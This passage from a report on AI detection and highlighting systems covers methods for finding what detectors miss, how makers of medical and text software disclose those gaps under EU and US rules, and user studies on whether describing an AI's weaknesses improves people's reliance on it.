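For highlighting systems, the most useful distinction is between badly placed boxes and missed targets. A badly placed box still draws a person's eye to roughly the right area, while a missed target has no box near it. Correcting every unmatched target would have gained this detector 15.3 points, and correcting only the missed ones would have gained 7.0. So more than half of the lost points came from targets that probably had a box on or near them.

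TIDE classifies a detector's errors but doesn't identify their causes. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) traced errors through the parts of detectors and found that the errors TIDE classifies as poor positions mostly began in the part that assigns labels. A developer who relied on TIDE alone might therefore try to repair the wrong part. The six error types also don't give users a warning they can act on, because "missed target" doesn't describe the targets.

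### Finding groups of misses and putting them into words

Toda and colleagues could calculate sensitivity by location because radiologists had recorded where each lesion was. Often nobody has recorded the relevant feature, so developers have to search for error slices. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines an error slice as a group of similar cases whose error rate exceeds the overall rate by more than a chosen margin. With a margin of 10 percentage points, the obscure lesions in Toda's study would qualify, because the program missed 50% of them and 20% of lesions overall.

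*HiBug2* (2025) describes two ways to search for patterns in a system's failures. In early methods, a neural network groups similar failures, and then a person or a captioning program describes what each group has in common. Newer methods label every image with features such as "night" or "partly hidden" and then look for combinations of features with many errors. Their descriptions are easier to understand, but the number of combinations grows very quickly as features are added.

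For text, a person can help group a model's errors. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, studied a model that detects toxic comments. Their software chose which of the model's errors to show to a person, who judged whether they belonged to the same group. For several groups, the person had to check only 2% to 10% of the cases.

Language models can now write the descriptions themselves. GH-ESD, a method from Apple that Zhang, Wang and colleagues present in *GH-ESD* (2025), works in three steps:

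1. A language model lists conditions that could cause a detector to fail, such as "bicycle at night". A second model describes parts of sample images, and the language model turns features that recur into further candidates.
2. For every object in the test set, and every place where the detector made an error, a model that can read images answers whether the description fits. If its scores for "yes" and "no" are y and n, the fit is eʸ/(eʸ + eⁿ), a number between 0 and 1.
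3. The software keeps a description only if errors become more common as the fit increases. It examines the cases with a fit above 0.5 and requires a slope of more than 0.2 somewhere among them, which means that the error rate rises by more than 2 percentage points for each 0.1 of fit.

The last step removes plausible but wrong guesses. For instance, the method rejected "very distant cars" because errors did not rise consistently as photographs matched that description more closely. The result for cars mostly hidden by trees was inconclusive because the photographs contained too few of them.

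To test GH-ESD, three researchers studied the errors of four detectors and defined 21 error patterns, and annotators then labelled the matching cases by hand. On average, 73% of the ten cases that GH-ESD ranked highest for each pattern belonged to it, compared with 63% for HiBug2. For missed objects, the figures were 79% and 72%. GH-ESD produced 102 descriptions, which covered 90% of the patterns, and 74% of the descriptions matched a known pattern. HiBug2 produced 3,666 combinations of features, which covered 71% of the patterns.

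These results probably overstate how well the method works. The researchers removed every error that did not belong to one of their patterns, which made the remaining patterns easier to find. They also used Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge whether the descriptions matched the patterns, and the same model had helped write the descriptions.

A retraining experiment gives more independent support. Zhang, Wang and colleagues retrained a detector with extra weight on photographs that fitted the description "bicycle partially occluded by a person". Average recall for bicycles rose from 39.3% to 47.1%, compared with 41.1% after ordinary retraining on bicycle photographs. The description had therefore identified a real weakness. But 102 descriptions are too many for a user to remember, so someone would still have to choose the few that matter.

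### What a test set cannot show

As in the test of Lunit's program, Toda and colleagues had no CT scans to check the X-rays against, so the 65 lesions include only those the radiologists could see. The test also had no lesions in the hardest to see of the five visibility grades. If such lesions exist in practice, the program's real sensitivity to obscure lesions is probably below 50%.

Checking the marks counted as false can reveal some of these gaps in the annotations. Bolya and colleagues examined the 100 background errors with the highest confidence scores from Mask R-CNN and found that 50 were really annotation mistakes, such as unlabelled doughnuts. This check works only where the system has marked something, so finding the other gaps takes separate evidence. Hendrix and colleagues had access to later scans, a cancer registry and the results of examinations with a camera inside the airways.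 Their test set included tumours that radiologists had failed to report at the time.

Using AI to help find the targets has a different drawback, because the list then contains more of the errors that models can find, which makes their misses look rarer. The list of errors in *JuICE* includes some that two language models found and native speakers then confirmed. The best recall was 58% on the full list, but no model exceeded 48% on the errors that people had found.

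Developers also can't use a test set to measure how well a system finds kinds of targets the set doesn't contain. Tekin's test contracts included no price restriction clauses, so the system's recall for them is unknown. Only nine of the 41 kinds of clause appeared in at least 30 contracts and were absent from at least 30. Even 30 cases give only a rough estimate, since Tekin points out that a system that succeeds in 27 of 30 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 74% to 96%. Automatic searches have the same limit, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that GH-ESD can miss a weakness if the test images contain too few examples of it.

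Test sets can also contain too many difficult cases. In *M-GATE* (2026), language models caught an average of 44% of grammatical errors, but the test used sentences chosen because they tend to fool these models. Their recall on an ordinary essay could be much higher.

Results may not carry over to another hospital or scanner. Fujifilm's program had performed well in an earlier study of screening scans, which consist of thin slices. Watanabe and colleagues used ordinary hospital scans with slices 5 mm thick, which blur small nodules. They suggest the thicker slices contributed to the program's lower sensitivity. They did not compare thick and thin slices from the same patients, so the difference could also come from the patients, many of whom had other lung problems.

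A description of what a system misses can become false after an update, even if the new model is better overall. Bolya and colleagues compared Mask R-CNN with a version designed to score its own outlines more accurately. The overall score rose from 58.1 to 58.3. The points lost to poor positioning fell from 9.3 to 7.8, but the points lost to missed targets rose from 7.5 to 7.8. Changing the threshold alone can have a larger effect. In Hendrix and colleagues' program, a new threshold raised the share of very subtle tumours found from a third to half. Developers therefore have to repeat the measurements for each kind of target whenever they change the model or the threshold.

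## How products tell users what the AI can and cannot find

A developer may know that a program misses half of the obscure lesions on chest X-rays, but doctors can act on this only if somebody tells them. The developer can tell them through a manual, a model card, a training session or a notice on the screen. These differ in how much detail they can include and who they reach.

### What users ask for

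For *Hello AI* (2019), a team at Google interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a neural network's predictions about prostate cancer. As well as reasons for particular predictions, the pathologists wanted to be told at the outset about the network's known strengths and limitations, its medical point of view, and what its developers had optimised it to do. They compared this to what they know about colleagues they ask for second opinions. For instance, a pathologist who knows that a colleague tends to grade cancers severely can allow for that when reading the colleague's opinion.

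These requests are some evidence against Ziadeh and Knoche's report that people who search images don't ask for global explanations. The evidence is imperfect because the network also graded the cancer, and users can't confirm a grade at a glance.

*Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team then wrote the introduction that the pathologists had asked for. Pathologists reacted far more strongly to misses than to false marks, which they expected to catch themselves, so the developers adjusted the model to put more weight on not missing patches of tumour.

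Designers of commercial products are more doubtful about how much users will read. In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) interviewed 20 designers and user researchers at IBM, whose products ranged from medical imaging to supply chains. Participants saw cards with questions that users might ask about an AI and, where time allowed, ranked the cards by importance. Questions about why the AI had made a particular prediction often came first, and questions about its performance repeatedly came last, especially for users with no background in AI and for less critical decisions.

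One designer could not imagine a doctor in the middle of work thinking "I'm so busy, let me read more about this AI", but did expect doctors to want some confirmation of how the AI reaches its decisions. Another said that doctors cared most about not having their workflow interrupted, so every added explanation had a drawback.

Designers ranked performance low partly because it is usually given as an accuracy figure. They thought lay users would struggle to interpret the figure, and that the AI might do worse on a user's own data than on the test data. But they wanted users to understand the AI's limitations. One who worked on medical imaging wanted to be able to tell users, "we know this fails in this way". Another pointed out that doctors will accept many false marks to avoid missing a tumour, so users should know how the developers had made that trade-off.

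The pathologists and the designers disagree less than they seem to, because the pathologists were encountering an AI for the first time, while many of the designers had everyday use in mind. The designers said that users ask about training data and the scope of the output mostly in the early stages and rarely from one case to the next. The pathologists' own requests are better evidence of what doctors want, since the designers were guessing at users' needs and all worked for one company.

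### Turning figures into advice

Cai and colleagues expected to answer the pathologists' questions with the usual measures, such as precision and recall, but these turned out to be of little use. A pathologist who knows a model's recall still doesn't know when to rely on it, because few pathologists know how often they themselves make mistakes on each kind of case. If the model misses some pattern 10% of the time, then a pathologist who misses it 30% of the time should be more reassured when the model finds nothing than one who misses it 2% of the time.

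The engineers had already begun to compare the model with general pathologists, grade by grade. They found that the model was particularly good at telling grade group 1, the lowest grade of prostate cancer, from grade group 2. Pathologists tended to choose the higher of the two. But pathologists did not find a table of these results helpful either. They wanted to know what to do when they were leaning towards grade group 2.

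Based on this finding, the team advised pathologists who were unsure between the two grades to consider the software's suggestion carefully when it chose the lower one. This advice went into slides that 20 pathologists read before using the software in a study. The slides also described the training data, the experts who had labelled it, and the cases that tend to cause errors. The pathologists then received a short summary in each of the study's eight weeks.

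In a survey afterwards, participants named the advice about the two grades as the most useful part, though only nine of the 17 who answered mentioned it. Those nine graded more accurately with the software than the other eight (78% compared with 72%), but Cai and colleagues made this comparison after the fact and do not claim that the advice caused the difference. One participant said they should have reread the material after a couple of weeks. The researchers conclude that reminders should be part of daily work.

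Advice about misses is harder to write in this form. The advice about grades applies when the pathologist already has a doubt, but a doctor who is about to make an omission error has none, because nothing on the image has caught their attention. Advice about misses therefore has to be tied to something that happens in every case. For the invented X-ray program that finds only 40% of rib fractures, the advice might be "Before you close an X-ray with no marks, look along the ribs."

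The Google team also could not answer some of pathologists' most natural questions, such as how the model handled crushed tissue or growth patterns that pathologists themselves found difficult. This was because the experts who labelled the slides had recorded only the grade of the cancer. Adding the missing labels would have taken up a lot of experts' time, so the team put it off until the model had stopped improving and the engineers needed to find out where it was failing. The team then used the same labels to find those failures and to answer the pathologists' questions.

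Different engineers knew other things about the model. They knew, for example, that it sometimes drew a boundary through the middle of a single gland and called one half cancerous and the other healthy, which no pathologist would do. Nobody had kept a list of such errors. The team wrote a questionnaire to collect this kind of information from engineers, but had to reword the questions to get useful answers. One engineer, when asked what information a model takes in, replied "images and metadata", but mentioned the progress of the disease over time when asked what the model leaves out that a doctor would normally consider.

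### Model cards, manuals, lists and notices

The model card is the best-known standard format for describing an AI model. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) and wanted developers to include test results broken down by group. Their first example, a card for a program that detects smiles in photographs, gives separate miss rates for younger and older men and women. A card like this is a behaviour description, at least for the groups it covers.

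Model cards are mainly for developers and buyers who are choosing a model. Cai and colleagues suggest that such documents would be more useful to the people who work with the model if they also gave advice based on their figures.

Instructions for use are the manual that comes with a product, and the law requires them for medical devices. They have room to list the AI's sensitivity to every kind of target. However, a radiologist may never open the manual if the hospital's IT department installed the program.

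Many makers also publish a list of what their software looks for. Users can learn from what is missing, because the software has zero sensitivity for anything it was not built to find. Tekin's contract system could not find source code escrow clauses for this reason. But the list does not show how often the software misses the items on it.

A notice in the interface reaches the person looking at the marks, but it has room for only a sentence or two. Makers often use the space for a general warning. Microsoft's Presidio, free software that finds personal data in text, comes with the warning that "there is no guarantee that Presidio will find all sensitive information". This is true of every program of its kind. It gives users a reason to check everything but doesn't help them decide where to start.

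Microsoft's own researchers have recommended telling users more than this. Liao and colleagues note that these researchers published 18 guidelines for AI systems in 2019, including that designers should make clear what a system can do and how well it can do it. For a highlighting system, that means listing its targets and giving its sensitivity to each. Liao and colleagues object that the guidelines don't include instructions for achieving this.

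Microsoft has since added design patterns with more practical detail. Microsoft's *Pattern 11B* covers global explanations. It recommends them when users want to understand the system's reasoning, or when a policy or regulation requires an explanation, and it warns against four mistakes:

- explanations so vague that they would fit any system
- explanations that misrepresent how the system works
- more information than the user can take in
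- explanations that make the AI seem more capable than it is, or like magic

The pattern belongs to a guideline about why a system did what it did, so it leads designers to explain the model's logic. A designer who followed it could still leave out what the system misses. A designer who wants to tell doctors that a program overlooks rib fractures would get more help from the guideline about how well a system works.

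### Instructions for software that marks X-rays

Manufacturers of medical products usually state precisely what their products detect, because the regulator clears a device only for a specified use. Samsung's FDA-cleared Auto Lung Nodule Detection marks suspected nodules between 10 and 30 mm across on frontal chest X-rays of adults. Samsung intends it as a second reader, used after the doctor's own reading, and rules it out for patients with lung lesions other than nodules. A doctor who knows the size range will not take an unmarked X-ray as evidence that there is no 6 mm nodule. The description doesn't include how many nodules within that range the program misses, or where the missed ones tend to be.

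*Modern Breast Cancer Detection* (Nover, Jagtap and colleagues, 2009) reports that when the first widely used mammogram programs came out, the FDA required radiologists to interpret a digital mammogram before seeing the software's marks. The software did not mark every suspicious area, so radiologists were also not allowed to dismiss their own findings just because they were unmarked.

A study of screening that Nover and colleagues summarise shows what the second half of the rule is worth. In the study, by Freer and Ulissey, radiologists found 41 of 49 cancers on their own, and the software found 40. Looking at the marks led the radiologists to the eight cancers that they had overlooked, an increase of 19.5%. From these figures it is possible to work out how the two sets of findings overlapped:

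| | Cancers |
|---|---|
| Found by both radiologist and software | 32 |
| Found only by the radiologist | 9 |
| Found only by the software | 8 |
| Total | 49 |

Radiologists who followed the rule would find all 49 cancers. Those who accepted the software's marks but dropped every unmarked finding would find 40, one fewer than without the software. The table can't include cancers that both the radiologists and the software missed, so the true number of misses may be higher.

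Radiologists can apply the rule without knowing what the software tends to miss, which makes it easy to remember. But it protects only findings they have already made, not cancers they pass over because they search too quickly. The radiologists in Tuscany whom Ciatto and colleagues tested seem to have dropped unmarked findings anyway.

It could also have helped radiologists to know which kinds of target the software finds best. Nover and colleagues cite a study by Brem and others in which the software was more accurate on microcalcifications, tiny specks of calcium that can be an early sign of cancer, than on masses. A radiologist who knew this and was short of time would look for masses first, provided that masses are not much rarer or less dangerous. Most of the marks on a mammogram were no help in deciding what to look for first, since radiologists in the screening study rejected 97.4%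 of them.

### What makers of text software disclose

Turnitin sells software that checks students' essays and highlights passages that an AI probably wrote. In 2023, the company said that it accepted missing roughly 15% of AI-written text so that it would wrongly flag fewer than 1% of human-written documents. This statement is unusually frank, and it explains that the company made this choice because a false accusation harms a student more than overlooking some AI writing harms a teacher.

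The 15% is an average, so a teacher can't use it to work out which passages the software is likely to miss. Turnitin's list of what the software examines is more helpful. The software needs a minimum amount of continuous prose and does not assess poetry, computer code, tables or bullet points, so a teacher can't conclude anything from an unmarked bulleted list.

The report also has a threshold that users can see. If the software estimates that between 1% and 19% of a document is AI-written, it shows an asterisk instead of the figure and highlights nothing, because false marks are more common at this level. A teacher who sees the asterisk knows that the software found something but did not show it. If an X-ray program showed a similar sign for findings just below its threshold, it would warn doctors about nodules like G in the invented batch.

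GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, scans that code for passwords and access keys left in files by mistake. Its documentation lists the kinds of key the scanner recognises, company by company, and describes some of the gaps. For example, some services require two credentials that work only together, such as an identifier and a secret key, and the scanner raises an alert only if both are in the same file.

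GitHub can say exactly what this gap is because programmers wrote the rule that causes it. They chose the rule to reduce false alarms, and could tell what it would miss without a test set. Developers have to measure a neural network to find its gaps, which are rarely as clearly defined. Programmers who use GitHub's tool can also work around its gap by checking for keys in separate files or adding their own search pattern.

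### European law

Two articles of the European Union's AI Act are directly relevant to what users learn about a system's misses, but they apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. This class includes medical imaging software that must be assessed by an outside body under the medical device rules, and some software used in education, employment and law enforcement. It would generally not include a program that highlights clauses for a company's lawyers.

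The European Commission's *Article 13* requires a high-risk system to come with instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". The instructions must state the system's intended purpose, its limitations, its expected accuracy and the measures of accuracy used, as well as any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy.

The article does not explicitly require makers to report sensitivity by kind of target. But it does require them to report performance for "specific persons or groups of persons", when appropriate, so a maker may have to give separate figures for men and women or for different ages. A location behind the heart describes the nodule, not the patient, so the closest provision is the one about circumstances that affect accuracy. A maker who knows that the program performs badly there would find it hard to argue that this provision does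 not apply. A maker who has never measured performance there has less to disclose, unless the weakness was foreseeable. Google's team was in a similar position with crushed tissue until it added the labels.

Article 13 also concerns information for "deployers", the people or organisations that use a system under their own authority. For an X-ray program, the deployer is normally the hospital, so a radiologist employed there may never see the instructions.

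The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the maker of a high-risk system to supply it so that the people who oversee it can understand its relevant capacities and limitations and remain aware of automation bias. Both requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". A hospital could probably meet them with a training session, and the article does not require a notice next to the image.

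Under Article 26, hospitals and other deployers must take measures to ensure that staff use a high-risk system in line with its instructions, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training. If the instructions warn that the system can miss findings behind the heart, the hospital has good reason to pass that warning on to its staff.

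In December 2026, none of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July, because the technical standards that makers need in order to show compliance were late. Cooley, another law firm, compares the old and new dates:

| Kind of high-risk system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as education, employment and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
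| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Products that are already on sale on those dates are exempt until their makers significantly change the design. An X-ray program from 2027 could therefore remain in use for years without instructions that meet Article 13. However, makers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design stays the same.

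A weaker duty, covering staff's AI literacy, has applied to makers and deployers of all kinds of AI systems since February 2025. They originally had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, but under the July regulation they only have to take measures to support it. A general course on AI could meet this duty without mentioning what a particular program misses.

The rules for medical devices may change again before 2028. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the Act. The law firm Osborne Clarke explains that this would make the device regulations the main legal framework for them. The July regulation did not move them. According to Team-NB, an association of the bodies that certify medical devices, the Act's requirements therefore still apply to the devices directly, instead of becoming part of the device regulations.

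The European Parliament is still considering the Commission's proposal. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the health committee kept most of it, with some changes. The full Parliament was due to vote in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). Even if the move goes ahead, medical devices will still need instructions for use, because the device regulations have long required them.

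### US rules

American rules are more specific about misses, at least for software that marks medical images. The FDA's 2020 regulation on medical image analyzers requires the labelling, which in FDA usage includes the manual, to describe the patients, the intended users, the training those users should have and how they should read the images. The labelling must also warn of situations in which the device may fail or fall short of its expected performance, such as poor image quality or certain groups of patients.

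The labelling must also summarise the performance tests, with results broken down by relevant factors. The regulation's examples include the characteristics of the lesion and organ, the stage of the disease and the imaging equipment. This comes close to requiring a behaviour description. Toda and colleagues tested a program that did much worse on obscure lesions than on distinct ones, and the maker of such a program would be expected to report the difference.

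The requirement to describe how to read the images gives makers more choice than the old rule for mammograms did. One maker can have its program cleared as a second reader, which doctors consult after reading the images unaided, while another can have its program cleared to show its marks from the start. Doctors who move between hospitals may have to follow different procedures with programs that look alike.

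In January 2025, the FDA also published non-binding draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in general. It recommends that makers explain in plain language what a device does, how well it performs in different groups and what its known limitations are, and it includes an example model card for doing so.

Makers can satisfy both Article 13 and the American regulation by putting the information in the product's documents. Neither the EU nor the US requires them to show misses by type on screen to the person using the software. A radiologist who buys the software for their own practice will receive the documents, but one at a large hospital depends on an administrator to pass them on.

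### How complete the documents are

Audits have found large gaps in the public documentation of AI products. In *A Trustworthy AI Reality-Check*, Fehr, Citro and colleagues (2024) searched public sources, including makers' websites and scientific papers, for information on 14 AI radiology products on sale in Europe. They looked for answers to 55 questions about each product's development, testing, ethics and limits. A full answer earned one point and a partial answer half a point. The products scored between 6.4% and 60.9% of the possible points, with a median of 29.1%. Warnings about use in particular patient groups or medical settings were scarce.

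The American record is no better, despite more specific regulation. *Evaluating Transparency in AI/ML Model Characteristics for FDA-Reviewed Medical Devices* (2025) scored the public summaries of 1,012 devices from 0 to 17. The average was 3.3, and more than half gave no measure of performance. Many of these devices do not highlight anything, and the regulation on image analyzers does not apply to them.

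Both audits assessed only publicly available information. A hospital that buys a program also receives the full manual, which makers often keep off their websites, so it may know considerably more than the audits could measure. But a hospital comparing programs before buying one, or a radiologist without access to the manual, has to rely on the public documents.

*What's Documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently. The sections they left out most often included those on limitations and evaluation, where a reader would look for what a model fails to find.

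The designers at IBM gave several reasons why a company might limit what it tells users. Their teams had to protect proprietary data and avoid legal or marketing trouble, and teams with a release date were reluctant to spend time on explanations. One designer worried that a product could become a "victim of trying to be too transparent" if users saw its odd cases and lost confidence in it. A maker that publishes its misses also risks looking worse than a competitor that has not measured its own. Rules that require every maker to report the same breakdown would reduce this disadvantage.

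## Whether knowing the AI's strengths and misses helps users

Publishing which types of nodules a program tends to miss helps patients only if doctors then find more of those nodules. None of the main experiments on informing users tests exactly this. In most, the AI gave a verdict, such as a bird's species. In two studies, software marked places on medical images, but participants received a general warning or feedback on practice cases, not a description of what the software tends to miss. Only one of the two reports how often people found targets the software had not marked.

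### Descriptions shown with the AI's answers

Cabrera and colleagues tested behaviour descriptions on 225 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, each of whom classified 30 items. The task was to tell real hotel reviews from fake ones, name the kind of place in a satellite image, or identify a bird. For each task, one group worked alone, another saw an AI's answers, and a third saw the answers along with any behaviour description that applied.

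The researchers simulated the AI so that everyone would see the same number of errors. On 20 ordinary items it gave the right answer 19 times. The other ten items came from two kinds of case on which it did badly:

| Task | AI right on 2 of 5 | AI right on 1 of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | under 50 words | more than three exclamation marks |
| Satellite images | clouds and glaciers | meadows and golf courses |
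| Birds | cactus wrens and house wrens | red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers |

For instance, a worker who reached a review full of exclamation marks saw a note that the AI was 20% accurate on this type of review. Cabrera and colleagues expected such notes to help people catch the AI's errors, and they report some evidence of this. They also report that people relied more on the AI for ordinary items, which they had not expected.

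The evidence that the description helps users catch the AI's errors comes from the woodpeckers. Workers who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than workers without AI, because they accepted its mistakes. Workers who also saw the description did significantly better than those who saw only the answers. People could tell the two woodpeckers apart without help and only needed a reason to check.

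For the other five kinds of case, the descriptions made no significant difference. People had little to gain in the satellite task because they classified about 90% of the images correctly without help and noticed the AI's errors unprompted. The result for hotel reviews is more discouraging because workers didn't use information that would have helped them. A review is either real or fake, so a worker who reversed the AI's answer whenever the note listed its accuracy as 20% would have been right 80% of the time, while workers without AI were right on only 56% of reviews overall. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that workers did not know whether to override an AI that was probably wrong. Telling them to choose the opposite answer might have worked better than giving a percentage.

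The evidence for greater reliance is fairly weak. On the ordinary items, workers who saw the AI's answers, with or without descriptions, outscored workers without AI in all three tasks. For reviews, the advantage was about 14 percentage points with the answers alone and about 21 with descriptions added. But Cabrera and colleagues do not report a significant difference between these two groups on the ordinary items in any task. Overall accuracy, too, was significantly higher only in comparison with workers without AI, and only for reviews and birds.

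If the effect is real, it helped in this experiment because the AI was right on 95% of the ordinary items. With a highlighting system, it could also make doctors overlook more of the nodules that the program misses outside its known weaknesses.

The notes also appeared when people needed them, because software can count exclamation marks or recognise that its own answer is one of two similar woodpeckers. But it can't attach a note to a nodule it has not detected. It could show a general reminder on every X-ray, but people start to ignore messages that appear all the time, which is why Cabrera and colleagues kept their notes few.

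### Lessons on when to use the AI

Users can also learn about an AI's weaknesses before they start work. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, developed a way to produce such lessons automatically. Their main task was to say whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light. The AI answered yes or no, gave a confidence score and drew a box around any light it had found. The method has four steps:

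1. Record what people do. Twenty-five people judged photographs with and without the AI, and the software recorded when they were right and when they chose to use the AI's answer.
2. Find groups of cases in which people misjudge the AI. The software converts each photograph into a list of numbers, so that similar photographs have similar numbers. It then looks for a cluster in which one rule, either "use the AI" or "ignore the AI", would prevent the most mistakes.
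3. Describe each group. A language model, GPT-3.5, reads captions of 15 photographs from the group and five from outside it, and writes a description that separates them. The software then finds the outside photograph that fits the description best and the inside photograph that fits it worst, adds both to the examples and asks for a new description. It repeats this several times.
4. Teach the rules. For each group, the learner judges one photograph with the AI's answer available and finds out whether they and the AI were right. The learner then sees the rule, the description, how accurate people and the AI are on the group, and more photographs from it. At the end, learners repeat the lessons they got wrong.

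In the second step, a case belongs to a group if

‖w ∘ (z − c)‖ < γ

where z is the list of numbers for the photograph and the AI's answer, c is the centre of the group, w gives each number a weight, and γ is the radius. The symbol ∘ means that the software multiplies each difference by its own weight, and the double bars turn the results into a single distance. The software adjusts the centre, weights and radius to make the gain as large as possible:

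gain = mistakes people make now − mistakes they would make under the rule

Suppose a group consists of 100 photographs of highways at night. If people now get 30 wrong, and would get 18 wrong if they ignored the AI, the rule "ignore the AI" has a gain of 12. If people already ignored the AI on these photographs, the gain would be zero, however bad the AI was, so the method skips weaknesses that users already allow for. It also limits the size of each group, because a rule about half of all photographs would be too vague to teach.

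The comparisons in the third step make the descriptions more precise. GPT-3.5 first described one group as highways at night in clear, rainy or snowy weather, but left out that the roads were empty. The captions mentioned cars only when there were any. After the software added a busy city street from outside the group, and then other examples, the description became an uncongested highway at night.

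Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on people recruited online, with 50 participants in each version of the traffic light experiment. They ran a similar experiment with multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects. GPT-3.5 answered each question and gave a one-sentence explanation. In some versions, a recommendation to use or ignore the AI appeared next to its answer.

| | Traffic lights | Questions |
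|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI, after lessons, with recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Person with AI, recommendations only | 81.4% | 69.8% |

The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points, the only significant improvement over working with the AI without lessons. People also decided faster, taking 5.9 seconds per photograph instead of 7.8. Adding recommendations to the lessons did not help further.

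All participants, including those without lessons, read an introductory card, similar to a model card, that gave the AI's accuracy on groups of cases where it did unusually well or badly. On traffic lights, people who had read only this card did no better with the AI than without it. This is some evidence that practice with feedback helps more than a document, at least when people read the document once. On the questions, people who had read only the card scored much higher with the AI than without it, but the AI was also far more accurate than they were, so the gain is weak evidence that the card helped.

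The descriptions may have contributed little to the improvement on traffic lights. Another group in that experiment practised on examples and learned whether they and the AI were right, but saw no rules or descriptions. The software had chosen their examples by an older method. They reached 80.4%, and the 2.2-point difference between them and the people who had full lessons could easily be due to chance.

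The lessons made no difference on the questions. The recommendations alone seem to have lowered accuracy by about five points, though this was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. They also added six seconds per question. Mozannar and colleagues point to how much more accurate the AI was than the participants, and to its convincing explanations. Knowing that a subject is the AI's weak point won't help you if it still gets half of the questions right and you get a third.

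In the traffic light task, a light the AI missed had no box, just like a missed nodule. But Mozannar and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so the gain could have come from finding missed lights, rejecting false detections, or both.

### Predicting errors without being able to correct them

If people can't answer the questions themselves, their accuracy is a poor measure of what they learned about the AI. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) therefore repeated the experiment with a different measure in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*. Twenty people looked at 20 questions and said whether they would use GPT-3.5 for each. They then studied the descriptions that Mozannar and colleagues had used, and judged the same questions again.

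After the lessons, 18 of the 20 people were better at anticipating when the model would fail. The average improvement was large and very unlikely to be due to chance. So the lessons can help people anticipate an AI's failures even if the team's accuracy stays the same.

However, the participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, and no control group judged the questions twice without teaching. Accuracy also rose from 0% to 63% on questions that none of the descriptions covered, so something other than the descriptions probably contributed. The researchers had first tried online workers, but several misunderstood the task or gave nonsensical reasons.

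The results also varied by subject. Participants' accuracy at anticipating failures rose from 60% to 92% for elementary mathematics, which the descriptions mentioned. It fell from 64% to 12% for questions about moral scenarios, and from 50% to 8% for questions about machine learning. Participants seem to have applied descriptions to questions those descriptions didn't fit. A doctor could make the same mistake with a warning about "faint nodules", since doctors may differ on which nodules are faint.

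Poor descriptions may also have made the original lessons less effective. Stringham and colleagues tested several ways of finding an AI's weaknesses on questions whose subject or required skill was already known. A language model rated, from 1 to 5, how well each description matched a known weakness. The method of Mozannar and colleagues averaged at most 3.25 for any model and set of questions. Giving a language model all the wrongly answered questions and asking what they had in common often scored close to 4.

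To decide which weaknesses are worth teaching, Stringham and colleagues propose two measures:

coverage = errors in the group / all errors

error ratio = errors in the group / correct answers in the group

The chest X-ray program that Toda and colleagues tested missed 13 lesions. Ten of these were obscure, and the program found ten other obscure lesions. A warning about obscure lesions would therefore cover 77% of the misses, with an error ratio of 1 (ten missed to ten found). Nine of the 13 missed lesions were in the lower part of the lung, where the program found 24 others, so a warning about that area would have a coverage of 69% and an error ratio of 0.38. This is below the minimum ratio of 0.5 that Stringham and colleagues required in their own tests, but they add that a lower ratio may deserve a warning in medicine.

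The warning about obscure lesions scores better on both measures, although a doctor could act more easily on the one about the lower lung. Neither measure reflects whether users can recognise the cases a warning covers or find the target once they look. This matters for misses, because a doctor may correctly expect a program to overlook an obscure nodule and still be unable to see it.

### Explanations that raise trust too far

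Information about an AI's weaknesses can also make people trust it more than they should. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) showed this in an early experiment on visual search. Students looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US army base, and said whether a camouflaged soldier was present, with help from an automated aid.

The students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. Students given this explanation trusted and relied on the aid more, "even when the trust was unwarranted".

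The explanation therefore corrected students' misjudgement of a reliable aid, which they had good reason to keep using after a few mistakes. But it also made students more forgiving of an unreliable aid, probably because a mistake seems less alarming when its cause is known. Describing where an aid fails, and how often, might do less harm than explaining why it fails, because it helps people tell a good aid from a bad one.

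Dzindolet's students also got to see the aid fail, which users of highlighting systems often don't. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, gave 577 people a diagram-making AI that failed 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. People used it less when they saw more errors, though errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. A doctor who never learns about an overlooked nodule has no such reason to rely on the program less, so an explanation that raises trust could do more harm in that case.

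Asking people how much they trust an AI is a poor way to detect this danger. Cabrera and colleagues asked workers how much they trusted the AI, how helpful it was and whether they would use it again. The descriptions did not significantly change any of the answers, even in the bird task, where they had changed what workers did.

### Feedback on circled nodules

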